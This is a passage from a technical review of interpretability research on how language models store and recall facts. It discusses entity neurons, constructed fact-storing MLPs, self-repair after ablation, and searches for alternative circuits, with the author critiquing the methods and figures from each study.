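In one of two tests, they multiplied the activation of each of these neurons by a negative number. With a multiplier of −3, the model's score for recalling facts about Barack Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while its score for Donald Trump barely changed. The test caused this kind of selective damage for 131 of the 200 neurons.

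In the other test, they replaced the entity's name with "X", gave that position the average vector for all entities, and set the entity's neuron to the value it has when the name is present, or to a value further in the same direction. They used 109 questions that the model could answer with the name in place. A correct first token appeared among the model's top five predictions for 63.3% of these questions. The figure was 1.8% when they set another entity's neuron, or none.

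The gap between 63.3% and 1.8% is strong evidence that one neuron can steer the model to facts about one entity. The suppression test doesn't quite show that the neuron is necessary, though Yona and colleagues describe it that way. Multiplying by −3 reverses and triples the neuron's usual output instead of removing it, which could disrupt recall even if the model could still recall the facts well with the neuron silent. In the injection test, they chose the best strength for each entity from a range up to 200 times the normal deviation from the average, which they acknowledge makes the success rate optimistic.

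Some of the neurons may also be less specific than the name "entity cell" suggests. In the published list, Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid share a neuron, as do Troy and Helen of Troy, perhaps just because the names in each pair end in the same word. But the neuron for Paris stayed the same across several scripts, and the one for Obama stayed the same for most misspellings, so spelling can't be the whole explanation.

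The results are weaker in other models. Each row starts from the same 200 entities:

| Model | Pass the suppression test | Of those, pass injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

The athlete study found no shared set of neurons that mattered for all nine facts about Michael Jordan, but this doesn't rule out an entity cell for him. The two studies used different models, and the athlete study ablated neurons only in layers 2 to 6, which would miss a cell in layer 0 or 1. It also set neurons to their average instead of reversing them.

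Yona and colleagues suggest that entity cells give access to facts that the model stores elsewhere, in distributed circuits. The neuron would identify Obama, and later layers would supply his spouse and birthplace. This fits the tracing result that early states at the subject help only through later MLP layers. But the injection test alone doesn't establish it, because a neuron adds a fixed vector with thousands of dimensions, which could already contain a spouse and a birthplace in a form that later heads can copy. One could inject the neuron while holding the later MLP outputs at their values for the average entity. If recall then failed, the facts would have to come from those later layers.

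If access and storage differ, a model could pass the suppression test with one neuron and still have no small critical set for its facts. The neuron would be a bottleneck for access to those facts. A researcher could use it to identify which entity the model has recognised, which is useful for monitoring or control, but would learn very little from it about how the model gets from the entity to its attributes.

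### What storage looks like when researchers build it

Nobody knows the true storage scheme of a trained model, so there is nothing to check these interpretations against. One alternative is to build a network whose storage is known. Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, treat each fact as a pair of vectors, a key $k_i$ (such as "France") and a value $v_i$ ("Paris"). An MLP $g$ stores the fact if its output for the key matches the right value better than any other:

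$$g(k_i)\cdot v_i > g(k_i)\cdot v_j \quad \text{for every } j \neq i$$

The obvious design gives each fact its own neuron. It is easy to interpret, and ablating one neuron would delete one fact. But with $d$-dimensional vectors, storing $F$ facts this way takes about $dF$ parameters, while the information-theoretic minimum is only about $F\log F$. For 100,000 facts and 1,000 dimensions, this design needs 100,000 neurons and an efficient one would need about 1,700, ignoring constant factors. Each neuron in the efficient design has to help store many facts.

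Dugan and colleagues achieve that efficiency in two steps. The MLP first converts a key into a short code of about $\log F$ numbers, then expands the code into a full-sized vector close enough to the right value that the comparison selects that value. They find the weights that produce each number in the code by solving one set of equations for all the facts at once, so no weight is specific to a single fact.

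The follow-up by Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, uses a simpler design that makes the sharing explicit. Each neuron $r$ multiplies two random projections of its input, and the result is $\phi_r(x)$. The vector that the neuron writes is a sum over every fact:

$$b_r = \sum_{i=1}^{F} \phi_r(k_i)\, v_i$$

Given the key for fact $i$, the layer's output contains the right value, which the neurons reinforce together, plus fragments of all the other values, which mostly cancel. Garcia and colleagues call these signal and cross-talk. With $m$ neurons and randomly spread keys and values, the right answer wins by a margin of at least

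$$1 - C\sqrt{\frac{F\log F}{md}}$$

where $C$ is a constant.

The formula also predicts the effect of ablation, since silencing some of the neurons leaves the same design with a smaller $m$. Suppose the cross-talk term is 0.5 in the full layer. It reaches 1 only when a quarter of the neurons are left, so the guarantee would hold until a random three quarters of the layer had been silenced. In a layer of a thousand neurons, each carries about a thousandth of the signal for every fact. Accuracy would stay flat through most of the cumulative ablation curve and then collapse for many facts at about the same point, although the margins would have been shrinking from the start.

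This mechanism is distributed by construction. It needs many neurons, but any random set that is large enough will work. Testing neurons one at a time would make every neuron look unimportant.

It is less certain how closely trained models resemble this construction. Both papers cite measurements in which language models store facts at roughly the optimal rate, which is evidence against one neuron per fact as the general scheme. A model could still have dedicated neurons for its most popular entities, since the first six layers of Qwen2.5-7B have over 110,000 neurons. The baseball neuron is one difference from the construction, because a layer with random input weights would not be expected to contain one. Trained MLPs are also more efficient, since even the best constructed MLP in the 2026 paper needs 6 to 10 times as many parameters to store the same number of facts.

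Garcia and colleagues also prove that, under a mild condition, one can rewrite any MLP as a memory of this type by changing coordinates suitably. The theorem also covers the one-neuron-per-fact design, so it is not evidence that a given trained MLP spreads its facts across many neurons.

Knowing how a model stores facts makes one kind of editing easy. Garcia and colleagues changed 10% of the facts in a one-layer transformer by replacing its whole MLP with one that stored the updated set. This scored 0.999 on a combined measure of whether the edits worked and left other facts unchanged, while the best conventional editing method scored 0.550.

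To make a transformer rely on such an MLP, however, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, in *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, removed the residual connections and froze some of the attention weights. Otherwise, the transformer could memorise facts in its other parameters or bypass the MLP. An ordinary language model can do both, and it can also spread its facts over dozens of MLP layers.

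## What the rest of the model does when a component is removed

When an experimenter ablates a component, every later component receives a different input. Some of them change their outputs in ways that push the answer back towards what it was. Researchers call this self-repair. If ablating a single component has only a small effect, then either the component contributes little, or it contributes a lot and later components make up for its loss.

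### Direct and total effects

The single effects in earlier sections are total effects, because every later component recomputes its output after the ablation. To measure a direct effect, the experimenter ablates the component but holds all the others at their outputs from the intact run. This changes only the vector that the ablated component adds to the residual stream, so the direct effect is the drop in that component's direct logit attribution (DLA).

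If both effects are written as drops in the logit, self-repair is the gap between them:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta_{\text{direct}} - \Delta_{\text{total}}$$

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give the example of a head that adds 0.5 to the correct answer's logit. If ablating the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, changes in later components have restored the other 0.3. The logit can also fall by more than 0.5 if later components work worse without the head.

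### Factual recall in Chinchilla 7B

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) compared the direct and total effects of ablating layers in Chinchilla 7B, a 32-layer model from Google DeepMind. On 1,209 factual prompts, they ablated whole attention or MLP layers at the last token by replacing their outputs with outputs from 15 other prompts. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, since ablating a layer removes its own contribution and may also disrupt later layers.

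Two kinds of change explained the gap. In McGrath and colleagues' examples, ablating one attention layer made a later attention layer contribute more to the answer, while the other attention layers hardly changed. The late MLP layers normally lowered the logit of the model's top answer, an effect they call "erasure", and lowered it less after the ablation.

A model whose output is $y = x + f$, where $x$ normally equals some input $u$, illustrates the difference between erasure and self-repair. In the erasure version, $f = -x$, so $y$ is always 0. In the self-repair version, $f$ is 0 when $x$ is intact and $u$ when $x$ is missing, so $y$ is always $u$. Ablating $x$ doesn't change $y$ in either version, but only the self-repair version has another source for the answer. In the erasure version, $x$ never affected the output because $f$ always cancelled it.

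At the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two kinds of change together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Compensation was most predictable at layer 23, where the size of the direct effect explained 92% of its variance. Almost all of the compensation there came from MLP layers that erased less, and very little from attention layers that took over, so the image of a Hydra growing new heads when one is cut off fits this layer poorly.

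Self-repair doesn't require dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns to cope without them. Researchers had suspected that dropout caused self-repair, but this model self-repairs even though Google DeepMind trained it without dropout. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training may sometimes break components by itself, which would have a similar effect.

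### Rescaling and opposing neurons

Rushing and Nanda looked for self-repair on ordinary text instead of factual prompts, and ablated single attention heads instead of whole layers. They found self-repair in several model families, including for heads in the last layer of Pythia models. Pythia models run attention and MLP layers in parallel, so a last-layer head has no later component to compensate for it.

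The explanation is LayerNorm, the step that divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length before the model computes logits. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. If $s$ and $s'$ are the divisors before and after ablation, $\ell$ is the original logit and $d$ is the head's direct effect, the logit falls by

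$$\frac{s}{s'}\,d - \Big(\frac{s}{s'}-1\Big)\ell$$

Suppose the logit is 15, the head supplies 0.5 of it, and the ratio $s/s'$ is 1.02. Removing the head then lowers the logit by $0.51-0.30=0.21$. The 2% change in the divisor restores more than half of the head's contribution, even though no other component's output changes.

A study will find much more repair from LayerNorm if it measures the right answer's logit alone than if it measures a logit difference. If the head adds 0.5 to a logit difference of 3, the same rescaling restores only 0.05, so the difference still falls by 0.45.

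Rushing and Nanda estimated that rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They treat this as a rough guide because the fraction varied so much that they had to clip each value to between 0 and 100%. The ablation method also matters. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it contributed most, zero ablation always shrank the divisor, while resample ablation did so only 91% of the time.

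The other mechanism Rushing and Nanda identified is erasure by individual neurons. If a head adds $x$ to a logit and a later neuron adds $-0.7x$ as a result, removing the head also removes the neuron's contribution, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$. A few neurons can produce a large share of this effect. When they ablated one head in Llama-7B, the strongest repairing neuron restored at least a tenth of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases, although the layer has 11,008 neurons.

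The neurons that compensate for a removed component vary between prompts. When one attention head in Pythia-160M was removed, no neuron was among the ten that compensated most on more than 16% of the tokens. Averaging over prompts would therefore make the compensation look spread across many neurons, even if only a few contributed on any one prompt.

Rushing and Nanda think that self-repair interferes only a little with circuit discovery, because a few components usually matter far more than the rest and still rank highest after losing part of their measured effect. This argument doesn't apply to a distributed mechanism. If forty heads each have a direct effect of 0.1 and later components restore 70% of every loss, each head has a total effect of 0.03. A search with a threshold of 0.05 would keep all forty heads if it used direct effects, but none if it used total effects.

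### Scoring a component before and after a removal

If some components become important only when others fail, one can look for them by making the others fail first. Gong and colleagues turned this into a method called conditional co-ablation. The researcher supplies a primary set $S$ of components that seem to produce the behaviour, and the method ranks the rest as follows:

1. Run the intact model and record its logits, $z_0$.
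2. Ablate each candidate $u$ alone and record the change, $\delta_u = z_0 - z_u$.
3. Ablate the whole primary set together and record the new logits, $z_S$.
4. With the primary set still missing, ablate each candidate as well and record the further change, $\delta_{u\mid S} = z_S - z_{S\cup\{u\}}$.
5. Score each candidate by how much its effect has grown, and rank the candidates from most growth to least.

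The score is

$$\mathrm{growth}(u) = \mathcal{E}(\delta_{u\mid S}) - \mathcal{E}(\delta_u)$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ is the variance of the logit changes over possible next tokens, weighted by the intact model's probabilities and averaged over prompts. This is the same variance that approximates KL divergence for small changes. Subtracting the earlier effect matters because a component that is equally important in both conditions is not a backup, and its score is zero.

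Gong and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, with the three name mover heads as the primary set. Removing these heads lowered the margin between the right name and the wrong one by only 0.28, from 2.57 to 2.29. Also removing the eight documented backup heads brought the total drop to 1.30. They tested whether the method could pick out those eight from the 141 remaining heads without being given their labels.

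They measured success by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head. Random guessing gives 0.5.

| Score | Condition | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of ablating the head alone | intact | 0.603 |
| Best ordinary attribution score, from gradients | intact | 0.665 |
| Effect of ablating the head | primary set removed | 0.758 |
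| Growth in the gradient score | both | 0.938 |
| Growth in the ablation effect | both | 0.941 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from comparing the two conditions, since growth in the gradient score works about as well. The ranking also depends on which heads are removed. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 sets that best matched the name movers in depth and in the damage caused by removing them. Removing these sets instead of the name movers gave an average AUC of about 0.40.

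The AUC of 0.941 overstates how close the problem is to being solved, because only four of the eight documented backups were among the top eight heads. Some of the other four heads in the top eight may be backups that the original study missed, because holding the top eight at their intact outputs after the primary removal removed a further 0.90 of the margin, compared with 0.57 for the documented backups.

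Gong and colleagues also tested whether adding the recovered heads makes the circuit respond to ablation more like the full model. They removed the name movers from both the full model and the circuit, and compared the resulting drops in margin. The gap between the drops, which they call incompleteness, was 0.47 for the circuit without backups. Adding the method's top eight heads reduced it to 0.24, compared with 0.30 for the full documented circuit. Adding instead the eight heads with the largest effects after removal reduced it to 0.18, although only one of them was a documented backup. A small gap is therefore weak evidence that the added heads are the right ones.

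The evidence outside IOI is weaker. In twelve tests on four groups of heads in GPT-2 small, growth predicted which heads carried the repair with an average rank correlation of only 0.12. In eight other models, removing the heads chosen by the method damaged the copying of repeated sequences more than removing random heads did. But in three of those models, removing heads chosen by their ordinary single effects did even more damage.

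### A backup that looks irrelevant

Gong and colleagues' proof that ordinary scores can miss a backup uses a small constructed model. Let $q$ be 1 when the primary set is present and 0 when it is missing. Let $b$ be a backup with activation $a_b=1$, which becomes 0 under ablation. The logits are

$$z = z_{\text{base}} + \big[q + (1-q)\,a_b\big]\,w$$

where $w$ is the vector that favours the right answer. A second component, $n$, also has activation 1 but does not appear in the formula.

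In the intact model, $q=1$ and the bracket equals 1 for any value of $a_b$. Ablating $b$ therefore changes nothing, and the gradient with respect to $a_b$ is $(1-q)w=0$. The same is true of $n$. The two components have the same activation, the same gradient and the same effect when ablated alone, so any score calculated from only these three quantities ranks them equally.

Removing the primary set makes $q=0$, so the bracket equals $a_b$ and $b$ supplies all of $w$. Ablating $b$ as well then removes the answer, while ablating $n$ still has no effect. The growth score is positive for $b$ and zero for $n$.

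The proof shows that such a case is possible, so ordinary scores carry no guarantee. It covers only scores that treat each component separately, not scores that compare heads with one another in the intact model. Gong and colleagues ranked heads by how closely their output strength tracked that of the name movers, and this ranking identified the backups with an AUC of 0.93.

Weakening the primary set is also enough to distinguish $b$ from $n$. At $q=0.9$, ablating $b$ changes the logits by $0.1w$, while ablating $n$ changes nothing.

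### Ablations as doses

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the compensating components already act against the signal in the intact model, and that an ablation only releases this opposition. They therefore reject the idea that backups switch on when something fails. To test their account, they varied the signal's strength gradually instead of deleting it.

They gave four models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters each, pairs of statements that differ only in whether the stated fact is right, and asked for a verdict of "True" or "False". Suppose a neuron's activation is $a$ on the statement shown and $a'$ on its partner. With midpoint $m=(a+a')/2$ and contrast $\Delta = a'-a$, setting the neuron to a value $v$ gives a dose of

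$$\lambda = \frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta}$$

At $\lambda=1$ the neuron keeps its normal value, at $\lambda=0$ it has the same value for both statements, and at $\lambda=-1$ it takes the value it normally has for the other statement.

Standard ablations produce unplanned doses on this scale. For example, a neuron might have an activation of 4 on a true statement and 2 on the false one. Setting it to zero on the true statement is a dose of −3, which pushes the neuron well past its value for "false". On the false statement, the same ablation is a dose of +3, so it strengthens the signal it was supposed to remove.

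For each model, Ahmad and colleagues identified a core of one or two neurons that support the verdict. They set the core to a chosen dose and then measured how much other parts of the model contributed. These parts were single directions, such as the vector that one neuron adds to the stream. A direction's contribution $E_r$ is the margin lost when the direction takes the value it has on the partner statement, with the partner's core set to a matching dose. They found that it roughly follows a straight line, or affine law:

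$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda$$

Here $\mathrm{own}_r$ is the direction's contribution when the core is neutral, and $\gamma_r$ is how strongly that contribution depends on the core. If $\gamma_r$ is negative, the direction helps less as the core's signal gets stronger, and Ahmad and colleagues call it a counterweight. They call a direction with positive $\gamma_r$ a relay.

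One counterweight in Llama-3-8B is a neuron that suppresses the words "lie" and "lying". For true statements, its fitted line gives tiny values of −0.043 in the intact model, −0.011 with a neutral core and +0.021 with the core swapped. A counterweight in Gemma-2-9B matters far more, since its contributions to the two verdicts total about −2.1 in the intact model and +1.1 after the swap.

Of the 81 directions that the core could affect, 68 (52 counterweights and 16 relays) had a slope reliably different from zero. Ahmad and colleagues count these 68 as following the law, although they tested only for a slope, not for whether the relationship was linear. They chose the 81 directions because their weights favour or suppress words about truth and falsehood, so 68 out of 81 is not an estimate of the proportion across the whole model.

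Straight lines fitted to the results at doses of 1, 0 and −1 explained 65–91% of the variance in the results at ½ and −½, depending on the model. Joining neighbouring measurements with straight segments predicted the same points better, so the response is smooth but slightly curved. It also levels off beyond a dose of −1, where many zero ablations fall.

### Dormant backups and standing opposition

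The two accounts disagree about what compensating components do in the intact model. Gong and colleagues describe backups as dormant, and Ahmad and colleagues describe an opposition that is always there. Gong and colleagues' own measurements of direct contributions to the IOI margin fit neither description completely:

| Heads | Intact model | Name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | +2.52 | 0 |
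| 8 documented backups | +0.57 | +1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 |

The backups as a group already support the right answer, adding 0.57, and they gain 1.11 when the name movers are removed. The other 133 heads gain slightly more, 1.16, and switch from opposing the answer to supporting it. About half of the compensation among heads therefore looks like stronger support, and half like the removal of opposition.

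Earlier work on IOI had already found a case in which disrupting some heads weakened the opposition from others. Two heads in the circuit, the negative name movers, lower the right name's logit, and Wang and colleagues speculated that this guards against confident mistakes. *Copy Suppression* (2023) reports that when the name movers' contribution to these heads' input was replaced with one from other prompts, the two heads attended about equally to both names, so they no longer singled out the right one for suppression.

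In dose experiments on the IOI task, Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal from two name movers in layer 9 and measured ten heads in later layers. Seven followed their law, and all seven countered the change in signal. The negative name mover L10H7 responded most strongly, with a slope of −0.89, seven times as steep as the next.

Part of the disagreement is about words. A counterweight is defined by its slope, so a head that adds to the right answer in the intact model still counts as one if it adds more when the core is weaker. Calling that head's normal behaviour "opposition" is misleading. Even the perfectly dormant backup in Gong and colleagues' proof fits the law, because its effect is $(1-q)w$, a straight line in $q$ that reaches zero when the primary set is intact. A straight line therefore can't show whether a component was dormant, which can be determined only from the component's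 contribution in the intact model.

The law predicts that the response should grow steadily as the signal weakens, whereas a true switch would respond abruptly. Gong and colleagues found this steady growth when they scaled down the name movers in steps of a quarter. The average loss from ablating one backup rose from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. But both studies average over many prompts, and the average would also rise smoothly if a head switched on abruptly at a different point for each prompt. A test on single prompts would be more convincing.

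The two studies also disagree about head L10H6. Gong and colleagues use it as their example of a dormant backup, because its direct contribution tripled from 0.07 to 0.21 when they removed the name movers. In the dose experiment, its slope was not distinguishable from zero. The third name mover, which only Gong and colleagues removed, can't explain the difference, because it is in the same layer as L10H6 and so can't affect its input. More likely, the results differ because one study deleted the signal while the other swapped it, and because one measured direct effects while the other measured total effects. Ahmad and colleagues also report that all ten heads pass with a different reference, so the count of seven depends on which reference is used.

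Most of the effect in both accounts can be explained without LayerNorm. When Gong and colleagues held LayerNorm's divisors fixed, the backups still grew about 80% as much. Ahmad and colleagues calculated that rescaling could explain at most 4.5% of the response in the counterweights they checked, but they caution that this limit applies to swaps, not deletions.

### Compensation around a small mechanism

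A model can have self-repair without distribution, or the reverse. If one head supplies the whole answer and one backup replaces it when it fails, the mechanism has two components and nearly perfect self-repair. If forty heads each add 0.05 to the logit difference and removing one changes nothing else, the mechanism is distributed and has no self-repair. Conditional co-ablation would give all forty heads a score of zero, whichever was removed first, because the effect of each would stay the same. The method also starts from a known primary set, which a distributed mechanism may not have.

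Erasure is even weaker evidence of a distributed mechanism. When a neuron cancels 70% of what a head adds, the small total effect of removing the head accurately measures how much the head changed the output. The model may have no other component that can supply the answer.

In the true/false task, the rest of the model compensates for changes to a very small core, which is a single neuron in Llama-3-8B and two neurons in each of the other three models. Ahmad and colleagues found that swapping the core's activations for those of the partner statement removed 53–57% of the verdict margin.

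That share depends on the baseline. Swapping every activation in the model would reverse the margin, a change of twice its size. The core accounts for 26–28% of that change, which is still a lot for two neurons. But the core fails the removal test for a critical set, because almost half of the margin remains even when the core carries the signal for the opposite answer.

Identifying the core also reveals little about where the models store the facts, because the core can depend on processing spread across earlier layers that have already compared the statement with what the models have learned.

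The 70% figure from Chinchilla doesn't establish how much of the apparent spread in factual recall is due to compensation, because it comes from ablations at the prompt's last token. The MLP layers that Meng and colleagues traced act at the subject's last token, where they have no direct effect on the answer.

Backups are a poor explanation for Meng and colleagues' finding that restoring one MLP layer had almost no effect. They restored the layer's activations in a corrupted run. If that layer alone could supply the fact, restoring it should have brought the answer back, whether or not the layer had a backup. However, later layers could have hidden its effect by erasing its output.

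A more direct test would ablate one of these MLP layers in a clean run while fixing the outputs of the other MLP layers at the subject's last token to their normal values. If one layer is dominant and the others had been compensating for its loss, ablating it would now do serious damage. If ten layers contribute equally, ablating any one of them would still remove only about a tenth of the effect.

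## Searching for different sets of components that do the same job

Ablating a component shows whether a model can work without it, but not which other components could do the same job. To find those, researchers can identify one set of components that is enough for a behaviour, then search for a different set that is also enough. They have done this with whole layers for factual recall and with edges for the IOI task, and usually found a second set. It is often hard to tell whether the two sets are separate mechanisms or two samples from one large mechanism.

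### Which layers have to process the subject

Hochman and colleagues asked which layers must process a subject before the model can answer a question about it. They used 2,000 facts for each of two models, Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Qwen3 8B (36 layers), and kept only prompts, such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", that the model completed correctly. They treated each whole layer, attention and MLP together, as a single component acting at the subject's tokens.

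One of the search's two operations, Lock, copies the subject's residual stream after one layer into all higher layers, so that the subject gets no further processing. The path ends at the earliest layer at which the locked model still answers "German".

Isolate tests a list of layers. The first layer on the list receives the clean embedding of "Angela Merkel", and each later layer receives the output of the previous one on the list. The skipped layers receive activations from a prompt about Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English. If the model still outputs "German", it can process Merkel without the skipped layers.

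Hochman and colleagues build the path greedily, always trying the longest jump first. In their example, the path must end by layer 9. Jumping from the embedding into layer 5 makes the model answer "English", but jumping into layer 4 works, and from there the longest successful jump is to layer 8. To find an alternative path, they run the search again without the limit on where it must end.

| | Llama, primary | Llama, alternative | Qwen, primary | Qwen, alternative |
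|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean path length, counting the embedding | 5.91 | 9.47 | 7.97 | 10.47 |
| Mean final layer | 4.61 | 13.93 | 7.97 | 18.06 |

The second search returned a different path for 80.1% of facts in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen. A path counts as different if even one layer changes, but on average the alternatives are much deeper.

The path lengths are good evidence against the idea that one layer retrieves each fact. The evidence that retrieval skips layers is weaker, at least for Llama. Counting layers from 0, the average Llama path has about 5.6 layers available and skips 0.7 of them. Two thirds of Llama's primary paths skip none. Qwen's skip about two layers out of nine, and 78.6% of them skip at least one.

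### Two paths from one sum

A single additive mechanism could produce both a primary and an alternative path. Suppose ten layers each add 0.3 in favour of "German", and "English" starts 2 ahead, so any seven layers are enough to put "German" ahead. Locking first works after layer 7, and the search can't skip any of the first seven layers, so the primary path is layers 1 to 7. Without the limit, the longest possible first jump skips layers 1 to 3, so the search returns layers 4 to 10.

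Each path needs all of its layers, even though all ten layers do exactly the same job. If later layers added less than early ones, the second path would need more layers, as the real alternatives do.

Hochman and colleagues joined the start of a primary path to the end of the alternative path for the same fact, and at least one such hybrid worked for about a third of facts in each model. This suggests that the layers are partly interchangeable, which would help explain why editing can succeed at layers that tracing doesn't pick out.

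Other results show that the paths do more than accumulate information at one position. Recall failed for 44.5% of Llama's primary paths and 56% of Qwen's when the higher layers received only the subject's final state and everything before it was counterfactual. In these cases, recall also depends on the rest of the prompt reading the subject's earlier states.

The greedy search probably undercounts workable paths, because it can miss a shorter path that starts with a shorter jump and it returns at most two paths per fact. It also creates conditions that never occur in normal use, such as feeding a raw embedding into layer 10. The location of the "backup" depends partly on what fills the gaps. When Hochman and colleagues filled them with the last state on the path instead of Bill Gates's activations, path lengths hardly changed, but Llama's alternatives ended at layer 17.7 on average instead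 of 13.9.

They also acknowledge that the intact model may never use the alternatives, which could be remnants of training. The lock test can't determine whether the model uses them, because it shows only that the model doesn't need later processing of the subject. That processing could still have an effect.

### Pushing the second circuit away from the first

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, made the search for alternatives explicit by penalising overlap. (This is a different team from the one that sorted circuits into AND, OR and ADDER gates.) They started with DiscoGP, a method that trains an on-off mask for every edge and sets everything outside the circuit to zero. After finding one circuit $R$, they trained a new mask to minimise

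$$J = J_0 + \frac{\lambda}{|E|}\sum_{e\in R}\sigma(l_e)$$

Here $J_0$ is DiscoGP's own objective, which rewards a circuit that does the task, has few edges, and leaves the rest of the model unable to do the task. In the added term, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty and $|E|$ is the number of edges in the model. Each edge $e$ has a trainable number $l_e$, which $\sigma$ converts to a value between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly the search favours keeping the edge. The term grows when the new circuit reuses edges from the old one.

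On IOI in GPT-2 small, this produced two circuits that both ranked the right name above the other name on every prompt. The circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 of the model's roughly 32,500 edges. They shared only 96 edges, which is 4.1% of the edges found in either circuit. Two random circuits of the same sizes would share about 46. By the same percentage measure, two runs without the penalty and with different random seeds overlapped by 18.5%. On eight other tasks, mostly grammatical, the penalised pairs overlapped by between 5% and 11%.

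The circuits overlap much more in nodes than in edges. For the two IOI circuits, the node overlap is 64.2%. Both contain only a small share of the model's edges, but they use 68% and 73% of its nodes, so neither is a small set of components.

The two circuits also don't behave like independent mechanisms. If either could do the job in the intact model, removing the first should leave the second working. Removing the first circuit leaves 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges, along with some 30,000 others, but accuracy falls to 46%, about what guessing between two names would give. Either the second circuit needs the 96 edges it shares with the first, or it works only when the experimenter also silences the rest of the model.

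Chen and colleagues then repeated the search until they had 20 IOI circuits, which averaged 929 edges and 99.6% accuracy. Only 11 edges appeared in all 20 circuits, and the researchers take the shrinking intersection as evidence that no common core exists. But 20 random circuits of this size would share no edges. They would also cover about 14,300 different edges in total, whereas the circuits found by the search covered 7,382, despite the penalty.

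The 11 shared edges alone are enough to get over 90% of prompts right, so the other 900 or so edges in each circuit raise accuracy by less than ten points. The overlap is low mostly because of edges that hardly affect accuracy.

### Many subsets, few distinct outputs

Chen and colleagues propose the Distributive Dense Circuit Hypothesis to explain why such circuits exist. It holds that a task will have several faithful circuits with little overlap. They treat a circuit's effect as the sum of its edges' contributions, so different sets of edges can have the same effect. For example, if four edges contribute 1, 2, 3 and 4, the first and last add up to 5, and so do the middle two.

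With enough edges, coincidences like this become unavoidable. Suppose a model has $E$ edges and we consider all circuits of $s$ edges, where no edge contributes more than $B$ to any output. We compare circuits on $D$ numbers, such as one logit difference for each of $D$ prompts, and treat values within $\delta$ as equal. Two circuits must then match whenever there are more circuits than distinguishable outputs:

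$$\binom{E}{s} > \left(\left\lceil \frac{2sB}{\delta}\right\rceil + 1\right)^{D}$$

A stricter version of the condition guarantees a matching pair of component sets with low overlap. If the outputs of both sets are also close enough to the full model's, relative to the gap between the full model's top two logits, then both sets and the full model make the same predictions.

The last step of the proof assumes, without deriving it, that the circuits are close to the full model. Counting shows only that two circuits agree with each other, which they would also do if they failed in the same way.

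The guarantee also covers only a small number of prompts. In the proof's simplified graph, GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 13 removable terms each. These 156 terms form at most about $6\times10^{45}$ circuits of any one size. If each prompt's logit difference can take ten distinguishable values, the inequality behind the guarantee fails beyond 45 prompts, though matching circuits may still exist.

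Even a version with no flaws would show how many adequate subsets there are, not how many mechanisms. In the earlier example of forty equal edges, any thirty made an adequate circuit, but the model had only one mechanism, which used all forty.

### Three edges on one path

Chen and colleagues next searched the 11 shared edges for the smallest subset that could still do the task. They found three edges that form a single path. The first runs from the input to the first MLP layer, the second from there to the value input of head L10H7 (which determines what the head copies), and the third from that head to the output. With everything else set to zero, the model chooses the right name 86.7% of the time.

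The researchers then deleted the edges from the otherwise intact model:

| Edges deleted | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Input → first MLP | 99.9% |
| First MLP → L10H7 | 99.9% |
| L10H7 → output | 99.8% |
| Any two of the three | 31.3–31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

A search that deletes one edge at a time would discard all three edges, although deleting any two badly damages the behaviour. So a small set can be critical even when no single member is. The three edges nearly pass every test for a critical set, because they are almost sufficient alone, removing them destroys the behaviour, and cutting any one of them in the isolated circuit would disconnect the input from the output. This result fits poorly with the paper's argument against privileged cores.

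Each of the 20 circuits contains these three edges, so removing any circuit also removes all three, and removing those three alone is enough to break the model. We therefore can't learn anything from the completeness test about the other 900 or so edges in each circuit.

The deletion results are hard to explain because the model seems to need at least two of the three edges. If the edges mattered only as links in one path, cutting one would do as much damage as cutting all three. If they were parallel sources and one was enough, the model would survive losing two.

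Deleting the third edge changes accuracy by less than half a point. If each deletion were lowering the logit difference without affecting accuracy until the second, the third should make accuracy clearly worse.

Another possible explanation is that later components compensate. Without the head's direct edge to the output, its value input can affect the answer only through later components that receive the head's output, which in this model are the MLP in layer 10 and all of layer 11. For this explanation to hold, those few components would have to reverse the answer on most prompts.

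The near-identical scores after any two deletions may instead mean that zero ablation breaks the model in the same way each time, or that the evaluation is faulty. An accuracy of 31% is well below the 50% expected from guessing, so the damaged model is biased toward the wrong name. Reporting the logit difference for every combination and repeating the deletions with mean or resample ablation would help distinguish these explanations.

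L10H7's success in the three-edge circuit is also puzzling, because it is a negative name mover, and removing it from the intact model should help the right name, if anything. It probably succeeds because the circuit has no edges into the inputs that control where the head attends. Without them, the head should spread its attention evenly and lower the score of every word it attends to. "John" appears twice and "Mary" once, so the head should lower "John" more, leaving "Mary" with the higher score.

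If this is right, the isolated circuit solves the task by counting names, which the head doesn't do in the full model. Looking at the head's attention pattern in the isolated circuit would test this. So would checking the circuit's top prediction, because a circuit that suppresses every word in the prompt is unlikely to rank either name first.

### Splitting the task in two

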